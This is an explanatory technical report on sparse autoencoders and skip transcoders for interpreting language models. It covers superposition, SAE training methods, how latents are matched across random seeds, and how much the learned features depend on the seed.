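# Seed dependence of sparse autoencoder features and the case for skip transcoders

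## Sparse autoencoders and what their latents are meant to represent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can understand. In January 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, released two findings about SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026 in its conference version), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and found that the SAEs shared only some of their features. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Belrose found that skip transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output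 from itself, have features that are easier to explain, and that they replace the layer more accurately. Both findings bear on whether features are units that the model itself uses or one workable way among many of dividing its activity.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Part of each layer moves information between tokens. The rest, the feedforward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the list it adds back to the stream. The entries just after the nonlinear function are called neurons. An activation vector is any of these lists,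 taken at one place in the network for one token. A vector with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space, so it makes sense to talk about directions in that space and the angles between them.

There is little reason to expect the individual entries of a residual stream vector to be interpretable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply any invertible linear map to the vector and undo it in the weights that read from it. The model would behave exactly as before, even though the entries would have different meanings. Neurons are more likely to be interpretable because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meanings with single neurons. Even so, most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might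 be active on legal citations, Korean text and the word "stop".

Superposition is the explanation that Elhage and colleagues propose. A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in German") than it has dimensions, if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little. They demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One of them squeezes five artificial features into two numbers and then recovers them:

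$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are usually all present, training gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, four fit, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, all five fit, arranged as a pentagon.

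The pentagon also shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so with directions of length 1, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) in each neighbour. A negative bias b followed by the ReLU can remove that reading. But if both neighbours of a feature are active at once, the feature gets a reading of 0.62 and looks more than half present. Rare features are seldom active together, so the network gains more from storing them than it loses to interference. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

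It is less certain how much of this carries over to large language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from such small networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime people now have in mind, in which far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. It also cites recent work in which a meaningful feature has a more complicated shape than a single direction, which is a difficulty for SAEs because they look for single directions.

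### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition picture is roughly right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown collection, and the task is to find the collection from many examples of such sums. Mathematicians call this sparse coding or dictionary learning. An SAE does it with a neural network that has one hidden layer. In the form that Paulo and Belrose use, it computes

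$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d$$

where x is the activation vector (in their main experiments, the output of an MLP) and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix E has one row for each hidden unit, and multiplying x by it gives every unit a score for how far x points along that row; the vector e shifts the scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D has one column for each hidden unit. The output is the sum of the columns that belong to the surviving units, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant vector d. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible on average. For Pythia 160M, a small open language model whose MLP outputs have 768 entries, Paulo and Belrose used 32,768 hidden units and 8 billion tokens of text.

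In this report, a latent is one hidden unit of the SAE, together with the encoder vector that determines when it activates and the decoder vector that it writes. A feature is the concept or direction that a latent is taken to stand for. The dictionary is the full set of decoder vectors. Many papers, including earlier work from EleutherAI, also use "feature" for the hidden unit. That usage is unfortunate here because it assumes that each latent stands for something, which is the question at issue.

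For example, suppose an SAE has three latents for two-dimensional activation vectors. Each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same unit vector, and the three latents point at 0°, 120° and 240°, with e and d equal to zero and k = 1. For x = (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 0.9 for the latent at 0°, about −0.36 for the one at 120° and about −0.54 for the one at 240°. TopK keeps the 0.9, the decoder multiplies it by (1, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Three directions share two dimensions here, as in superposition, and the SAE loses the part of x perpendicular to the selected latent's direction.

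Without a limit on how many latents may be active, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning interpretable latents. There are three common ways to impose this limit.

The older SAEs use ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here z is the vector of latent activations, ‖z‖₁ is their sum (the L1 norm, since none of them is negative), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should remain. In the example above, with λ = 0.2, the best activation for the latent at 0° is 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the squared error doubles to 0.02. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that training could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction,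 by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer, so the usual method fixes every decoder vector at length 1.

TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it fixes the number of active latents directly. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule for image data, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI. The largest SAE in the 2024 paper had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. At equal sparsity, the TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and the gap widened with size. However, TopK allots the same number of latents, k, to every token, regardless of how complex its context is.

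JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a latent scores 0.2 when its feature is absent and 0.9 when it is present. ReLU keeps the false 0.2, and lowering the bias by 0.2 to remove it also reduces the 0.9 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.2 and keeps the 0.9 unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a penalty on the number of active latents (the L0 norm). Because that number does not change when a threshold moves by a tiny amount, its ordinary gradient is zero, so they train the thresholds with an approximate gradient computed from scores close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders, and often slightly better.

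EleutherAI's two papers mainly use TopK. Paulo had the idea of comparing seeds and ran all the experiments for that paper, and Belrose did much of the editing. Belrose came up with the skip transcoder, Paulo trained most of the models, and Shabalin helped write the paper. The training code is public in the sparsify library, and the trained SAEs from the seed experiments are also public, so others can check the overlap figures without repeating the training.

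### How researchers score the result

Two measures assess reconstruction quality. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and one no better than the average scores 0. If the average were zero in the example above, the error of 0.01 out of 0.82 would give a variance explained of about 99% for that vector. Loss increase is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The measures can disagree because a small error may fall on a direction that later layers depend on.

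How good an SAE's reconstruction appears also depends on the baseline used for the loss. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their largest SAE, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, which makes the model very bad. By the measure they prefer, the same substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also point out that good reconstruction does not make a dictionary meaningful, because an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each possible direction, and nobody would learn anything from it.

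Interpretability scores measure how well a written explanation of a latent predicts its activity. Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of latents by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which one language model sees 40 short passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation, and a language model then uses the explanation to make predictions. For the detection score, it predicts which whole passages activate the latent. For the fuzzing score, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. The simulation score, which is older and takes more compute, is the correlation between the latent's predicted and real strengths at every token. EleutherAI reports detection and fuzzing as accuracy on equal numbers of active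 and inactive examples, so guessing gives 50%. An explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is a good reason to report both.

These scores are noisier than the papers that use them tend to suggest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) held the SAEs fixed and varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE architecture did, on every metric and both models tested. For simulation on Pythia 160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable score, and the paper found fuzzing unreliable under every condition.

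Averages were more stable than scores for single latents. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while the ten best-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. So a gap of a few points between architectures in two different papers is weak evidence of a real difference. A large gap in averages is better evidence if both architectures were scored with the same pipeline, though van der Ben and colleagues would still want it repeated over several draws and corpora.

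### The hope of a complete list

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety, and in particular from the aim of Elhage and colleagues to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a network. Tests only show how a model behaves on the inputs somebody tried, whereas a claim that it will never deliberately deceive anyone covers all inputs. With a complete list of the model's features, one could check them all. Elhage and colleagues expected such a list to include features related to deception, because a model that represents the world will represent deception too. They therefore had a subtler claim in mind, for example that no feature concerned with deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation).

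Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described the goal as being able to claim that "a model will never lie". He suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, but called the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues counted any method that lists all the features as a solution to superposition, and saw finding the directions after training as one of three routes. Neither text was about SAEs as such, but SAEs became the best-known attempt to find the directions after training. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubted the strong form of the assumptions behind this strategy but thought weaker forms were probably true.

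Paulo and Belrose argue that the hope seems to presuppose that a network has a single objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Changing the seed is an easy way to test both assumptions together, because two runs that found the true list of features would agree except in the order of the entries. Agreement would not prove the list complete, since both runs could miss the same features. Disagreement matters more for some uses than for others. A researcher who finds a latent for legal citations has learned something about the model's activations even if another run lacks that latent. But to claim that *no* feature of a certain kind exists, or that none takes part in a given circuit, the researcher needs a complete list, and a dictionary whose entries depend on the seed cannot provide that.

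## How to tell whether two runs learned the same feature

Comparing the weights of two SAEs entry by entry does not work, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Take the three-latent SAE from the example above, with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and list them as 240°, 0° and 120° instead, moving each decoder vector along with its encoder vector. Every latent still gets the same score, TopK keeps the same one, and the decoder writes the same vector. The reconstruction is the same for every input, although the two encoder matrices now differ in every row. In general, for any matrix P that only reorders the latents,

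$$DP^T\,\mathrm{TopK}(PEx + Pe) + d = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d$$

The equality holds because TopK keeps the k largest scores wherever they are in the list, and the transpose of P then puts them back in their old order. Any comparison of two SAEs has to allow for this permutation symmetry. As a sanity check, Paulo and Belrose say a good method should conclude that an SAE and a copy with its latents shuffled have exactly the same features.

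### Matching latents one to one

Paulo and Belrose, who also keep the order of the training text the same for both SAEs, look for shared features in four steps:

1. Scale every encoder vector and every decoder vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.
2. Compute the cosine between every decoder vector of the first SAE and every decoder vector of the second. With 32,768 latents in each, this gives about a billion numbers. Do the same for the encoder vectors.
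3. Pair each latent of the first SAE with a different latent of the second, so that the sum of the cosines over all pairs is as large as possible. Do this once with the decoder cosines and once, independently, with the encoder cosines.
4. Count two latents as a shared feature if both pairings put them together and both of their cosines are at least 0.7. All other latents are unpaired.

The Hungarian algorithm can carry out step 3 without trying every pairing, which would be infeasible because even 20 latents have about 2.4 quintillion of them. Adding a constant to a whole row or column of the similarity matrix changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. The algorithm adjusts rows and columns in this way until it can read off the best pairing directly.

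Suppose that two SAEs, A and B, have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder vectors:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The simplest method matches each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B. A1 goes to B1 with a cosine of 0.95, A2 also goes to B1 at 0.80, and A3 goes to B3 at 0.90. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so this method counts three matches. The Hungarian algorithm uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 2.15. The next best pairing swaps B1 and B2 and totals 1.80. The cosine between A2 and B2 is below 0.7, so this method counts two matches.

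Paulo and Belrose initialize each decoder as the transpose of the encoder, but the two can diverge during training, so a latent may closely match one in another run by its encoder vector but not its decoder vector, or vice versa. Requiring both vectors to agree on a match is the conservative choice.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The largest of n such cosines is roughly √(2 ln n / 768), which gives a slight overestimate of 0.16 for 32,768 directions. So a latent whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.7 is a far closer match than random directions would produce by chance.

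Random directions are a weak baseline. When the encoder and decoder pairings disagree about a latent, the average matched cosine is 0.33, about twice what chance would give for the best match among 32,768 random directions. This is probably because MLP outputs do not spread evenly over their 768 dimensions, so even otherwise unrelated decoder vectors point into the same region. EleutherAI chose a cosine threshold of 0.7 by looking at the data, and it excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two pairings disagree. The matched cosines also fall into a high cluster and a low one, so a cut between them is less arbitrary than it would be in a smooth distribution.

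Two latents can pass the 0.7 cosine threshold and still write noticeably different vectors. At a cosine of 0.7, the angle between two vectors is about 46°, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that researchers should report every such score next to the score of a random dictionary. It also found that, when training compute was limited, decoder similarity between seeds could stay within 1.5% of the random baseline even after reconstruction seemed to have converged, so good reconstruction alone doesn't show that two runs learned similar dictionaries.

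### Other measures

The result of maximum cosine, the nearest-neighbour method from the example, depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from B instead of A, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, which gives two matches instead of three. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total cosine, which can break up a good pair. With rows of cosines (0.75, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.20), the best total is 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, so the pair at 0.75 is lost and neither of the chosen pairs reaches 0.7.

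These cases are uncommon in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents get the same cosine under both methods, and that using maximum cosine hardly changes the fraction of shared features. The exceptions are mostly latents like A2, whose nearest neighbour already has a closer partner.

Maximum cosine takes much less time and memory than Hungarian matching. For SAEs with 131K latents, EleutherAI's Hungarian matching took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, while finding nearest neighbours takes time proportional to the square. A program can also compute the similarity matrix in blocks without storing all of it.

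The saving makes it feasible to compare many runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4, and chose one of them as the anchor. For each latent i in the anchor, they estimated a reappearance probability, the chance that a newly trained run contains a close match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(v_i^{(0)}, v_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

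Here v_i^(0) is the decoder vector of latent i in the anchor, v_j^(k) is the decoder vector of latent j in run k, and N is the number of other runs (95 in the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues). The bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 runs, these thresholds correspond to a match in at least 91 runs and in at most 4. When they replaced nearest neighbours with Hungarian matching, the set of matched latents barely changed. The size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union was 0.978.

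Comparing two runs can only label a latent as matched or unmatched, whereas this estimate of how often a latent reappears can distinguish one that reappears half the time from one that almost never does. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of an estimate near 0.5 is about 0.05. The method requires many training runs, and its matching criterion is looser because the formula uses only decoder vectors.

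As a more demanding control than random directions, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large stable share. This is good evidence that the measure reflects something about the trained model, not just how SAE training behaves. Detection scores could still be high for the random model's latents, so they would not have revealed this difference.

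A third option is to drop the threshold and check only whether the encoder and decoder pairings give a latent the same partner. EleutherAI describes this test as more forgiving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of text and is not a study of seeds, but its results show how forgiving the test can be. When an SAE trained on 5 million tokens was matched with one trained on 500 million, both for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the two pairings agreed for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. In one pair with a middling cosine, the latent from the smaller run was active on medical words, especially about cancer, and its partner was active on mathematical expressions and code.

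Part of the agreement behind that 66.6% may also come from a common starting point. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2, because Google's interpretability team told them it had initialised all those SAEs with the same seed.

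*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Hungarian algorithm without a threshold, but it reports the average cosine over all pairs. In the three-latent example this is (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.72. The average would be the same if all three pairs had a cosine of 0.72, rather than two matching closely and one not matching. It is convenient for ranking training methods, but it doesn't show which latents to trust.

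Song and colleagues take the absolute value of each cosine, and so does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which otherwise follows EleutherAI's criterion. This counts opposite decoder vectors as a perfect match. But latent activations are normally positive, so two such latents push the reconstruction in opposite directions, and toy models of superposition store different features as opposite directions. I expect few such pairs in a large dictionary, but omitting the absolute value is safer.

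All of these methods compare weights. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead matched latents by their activity, using each latent's average activation on each of 50,000 images. They scored several training methods on CLIP, a model of images and text, for consistency across three seeds. Matching by activity and matching by decoder cosine ranked the training methods in the same order. The two approaches could still disagree about many individual pairs, so this result supports comparisons between training methods more than claims about particular latents.

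### Split features and borderline pairs

Suppose run A has one latent for legal citations to courts and another for citations to statutes, and run B has a single latent for all legal citations. If A's two directions have cosine c with each other and B's direction lies midway between them, its cosine with each is √((1 + c)/2). This is 0.707 when A's directions are perpendicular, just above the threshold, and 0.87 when c = 0.5. Under maximum cosine, both of A's latents count as matched, while the Hungarian algorithm matches one and pairs the other with one of B's remaining latents. If A instead splits the feature into three perpendicular directions, all equally close to B's, each cosine is only 0.58 and none of them match.

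Maximum cosine is the better tool for checking whether run B has anything close to the latent for court citations, which it does. One-to-one matching is better for checking whether the two runs produced the same list of latents, because it accounts for an entry that one list has and the other lacks.

A low score does not necessarily mean that either run is wrong, as Song and colleagues showed using artificial data whose true features they knew. When an SAE had as many latents as there were true features, runs agreed more when each recovered the true features better. When they gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine with the true features was 0.95, but only 0.77 between runs. With the extra latents, several could fit the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

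The other awkward case is a pair just below the 0.7 threshold. A pair with an encoder cosine of 0.95 and a decoder cosine of 0.69 counts as unpaired, while one with 0.71 for both counts as shared. Paulo and Belrose's examples don't show how much meaning changes around that threshold. At an alignment of 0.75, both explanations describe percent signs, while at 0.44, one describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other describes punctuation marks. They give no example in between. Below 0.7, they also deliberately picked pairs with a high-scoring explanation in one run and a low-scoring one in the other, so these pairs look more different than typical pairs at the same cosine.

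Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Raising it necessarily reduced the share of stable latents for every type, but the types stayed in the same order. It is therefore fairly safe to say that one type of SAE is more consistent than another, but the percentage of features shared depends on the threshold.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Researchers often remove a latent to see how the model's behavior changes. If two matched latents are the same feature, removing either one should have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into one vector per patch and refine those vectors layer by layer.

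Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. The Hungarian algorithm, applied to the decoder vectors, gave each sampled latent a partner in the four other SAEs, for 2,560 pairs per setting. Removing (or ablating) a latent means subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from every vector at one layer, then letting the later layers run on the result. Li did this for a latent and separately for its partner, on 500 images that had played no part in training. If δ is the change in the encoder's final output from the first removal and δ′ the change from the second, the output error is

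$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For instance, a partner whose removal has the right direction but half the size gets exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Latents in each SAE | Average active per vector | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
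| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The percentages are shares of all 2,560 pairs. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so in these settings the threshold worked well as a minimum requirement. It was much less reliable as a guarantee, since 208 of the 512 pairs above it (41%) failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 11% at layer 11. The layer 6 SAEs were very dense, with 552 latents active at a time, and the change had six more layers to pass through. Either could explain the higher failure rate, and the experiment cannot separate them. Raising the limit for passing from 0.1 to 0.5 only increases the share of pairs that pass at layer 6 from 7.5% to 16.3%.

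The controls suggest that the passes are unlikely to be coincidence. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the second SAE had random, untrained decoder directions. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches between their latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Matching decoder vectors alone are also insufficient. Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder vectors to different latents while leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every decoder cosine was exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs tested passed, because the latents wrote the same directions at the wrong times.

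It is possible to predict most results without running the later layers. The best cosine rule that Li found on a separate development setting required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, and it was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each of the three settings. The decoder requirement is far stricter than 0.7. The reason is visible in the error at the layer where the latent is removed, which Li writes as

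$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations over all image patches, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations. Suppose the two latents activate identically, so ρ = r = 1. At c = 0.7 the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit. Even with the most favourable r, the error is at least 1 − c²ρ², so it can fall to 0.25 only if c is at least 0.87. A pair near the 0.7 threshold may well stand for related things, but it cannot be a close substitute at that layer.

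Using this error directly, again with a limit of 0.25, Li mispredicted 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 using the two cosines. At DINOv2 layer 6, this rule took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the full test. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but its advantage held on new images and on a new sample of latents from the same SAEs. The rule can still miss a failure. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used to find the pair, so two latents can look interchangeable at the layer where they are removed and still have different effects later in the model.

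Li also tested for split features. If a latent in one run corresponds to several latents in another, removing the right group should reproduce the effect. Li tried adding up to eight latents one at a time, and also fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Adding latents gained almost nothing, while the weighted sum raised the number of passes from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs below 0.7 on either cosine, at most 11 passed with the weighted sum in any setting. So in these encoders, most latents without a good partner had not simply been split into several latents in the other run.

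It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Li's SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty and were trained on only 4,000 images, while the seed experiments on language models mostly used TopK and billions of tokens. Li also could not establish whether matched latents keep their meaning, because the available object labels fitted fewer than one in ten latents.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They matched latents between SAEs at different layers, replaced one latent with its match, and measured the effect on next-token loss and variance explained. The same kind of substitution test would be useful across seeds, although latents in different layers are more likely to differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also describe an anonymous 2026 benchmark, submitted to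 a machine learning journal, that compares cosine and optimal-transport matching across seeds and checks the matches with both removal and substitution.

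## How much overlap the seed experiments found

Paulo and Belrose found that the first two SAEs from their main Pythia 160M setup shared 42% of their features, so about 19,000 of the 32,768 latents in each SAE had no close counterpart in the other. Both SAEs reconstructed the output of the model's sixth MLP on the same text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset.

Latents with the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest. This fits the two clusters of close and unrelated matches described earlier. Overlap was lowest in the largest model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131K latents trained on an MLP shared only 30% of their features.

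An earlier EleutherAI blog post gives 53% for what looks like the same Pythia experiment. The layer, number of latents, amount of text, 0.7 threshold and two average cosines are all the same. In the post, adding a third run lowered the share of unmatched latents in the first SAE from 47% to 35%, while in the paper it took nine runs to get from 58% to 35%. Neither text explains the difference. The paper's 35% is more reliable than the post's because it is an average over nine choices of base SAE, while the post uses only one. But the paper's 42% comes from one pair, and the unexplained 11-point gap is a good reason not to rely on its exact value.

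### What nine runs add

In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that close to 60% of learned features could be seed dependent, but they left this out of the conference version. A single pair of runs cannot show how strongly a latent depends on the seed, because a latent with no counterpart in one run may have one in another.

They therefore trained seven more SAEs from new seeds and matched latents across all 36 pairs. For every possible group of two to nine runs, they took each run in turn as the base and counted its latents with no counterpart in any other run of the group. With all nine runs, about 35% of the base SAE's latents still had no counterpart.

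The share of latents left unmatched after eight comparisons, 35%, is far higher than it would be if all latents were equally likely to recur. If every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in a new run, 58% would be unmatched after one comparison, 34% after two, 11% after four and 1.3% after eight. A large group of latents must therefore have a very low chance of recurring. If that chance is close to zero, the other 65% of latents must account for nearly all of the matches, so they recur about 65% of the time on average. Some of them have a counterpart in all eight other runs.

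Some of the latents in this 35% could still recur in further runs. A latent with a 5% chance of appearing in each new run would be missing from all eight about two times in three. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law fitted the decline significantly better with a constant added, which suggests that the share would level off above zero, though this extrapolates from nine runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues examined this more directly by comparing each anchor with 95 other runs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on 1 billion tokens of residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Many latents recurred in almost every run, a smaller, distinct group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. They classed 52.2% of latents as stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and 9.8% as unstable (found in at most 5%). The average reappearance probability was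 about 0.75.

Both experiments found a group of latents that almost never recur, but the group was much smaller in GPT-2. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Gerasimov and colleagues would not call a latent that recurs 10% of the time unstable, yet it would go unmatched in all eight comparisons 43% of the time and so count toward the 35%. The experiments also differ in model, place in the network, dictionary size and matching rule, and it is hard to tell how much each matters.

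### Which latents recur

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent was active over 10 million tokens. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the ones that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, however, a significant number of unpaired latents fired more often than the average latent with a counterpart in every run.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. If all latents in those SAEs fired equally often, each would be active on 0.39% of tokens, so unstable latents fire about half as often as the average latent but aren't extremely rare.

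Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well firing frequency predicts stability. They trained three SAEs from different seeds on Pythia 70M, each with 8,192 latents, and called a latent stable if it had a close match in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. At k = 64, the chance that frequency alone would rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so this result does not cover the very rare latents, where Paulo and Belrose saw the clearest effect.

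A better predictor was the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which measures how crowded the latent's surroundings are. This scored 0.816, and combining it with frequency and four other statistics from the same run raised the score to 0.869. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable because every run would have to find them.

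They also checked whether the matched latents activate similarly. At k = 64 and k = 128, the median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its best match in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match. This supports treating such pairs in language models as the same feature, at least in terms of when they activate.

### Whether unpaired latents are interpretable

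Paulo and Belrose used EleutherAI's pipeline to write explanations for all latents in two of their SAEs, and tested each explanation on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well, so not all latents that fail to recur can be ignored as meaningless.

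Two of their examples involve legal text. One latent in the first SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation has a detection score of 0.865. The algorithm paired it, at an alignment of only 0.10, with a latent in the second SAE that responds to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages (detection score 0.56). Another latent in the first SAE responds to definite articles and other common words in formal legal writing, such as disclaimers and licences (0.91). Its partner, at an alignment of 0.27, responds to punctuation and short connecting words, and its explanation scores 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

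Paulo and Belrose deliberately picked contrasting pairs, so these examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The high scores are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test passages, since a score of 0.865 on 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.02. The second SAE might still represent Supreme Court citations, but with several latents, none close enough to the first SAE's latent to count as a match.

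Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 were also interpretable, but mostly in a shallower way. They kept only latents whose explanations had a detection score above 0.7 and compared the wording. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to negations such as "no longer".

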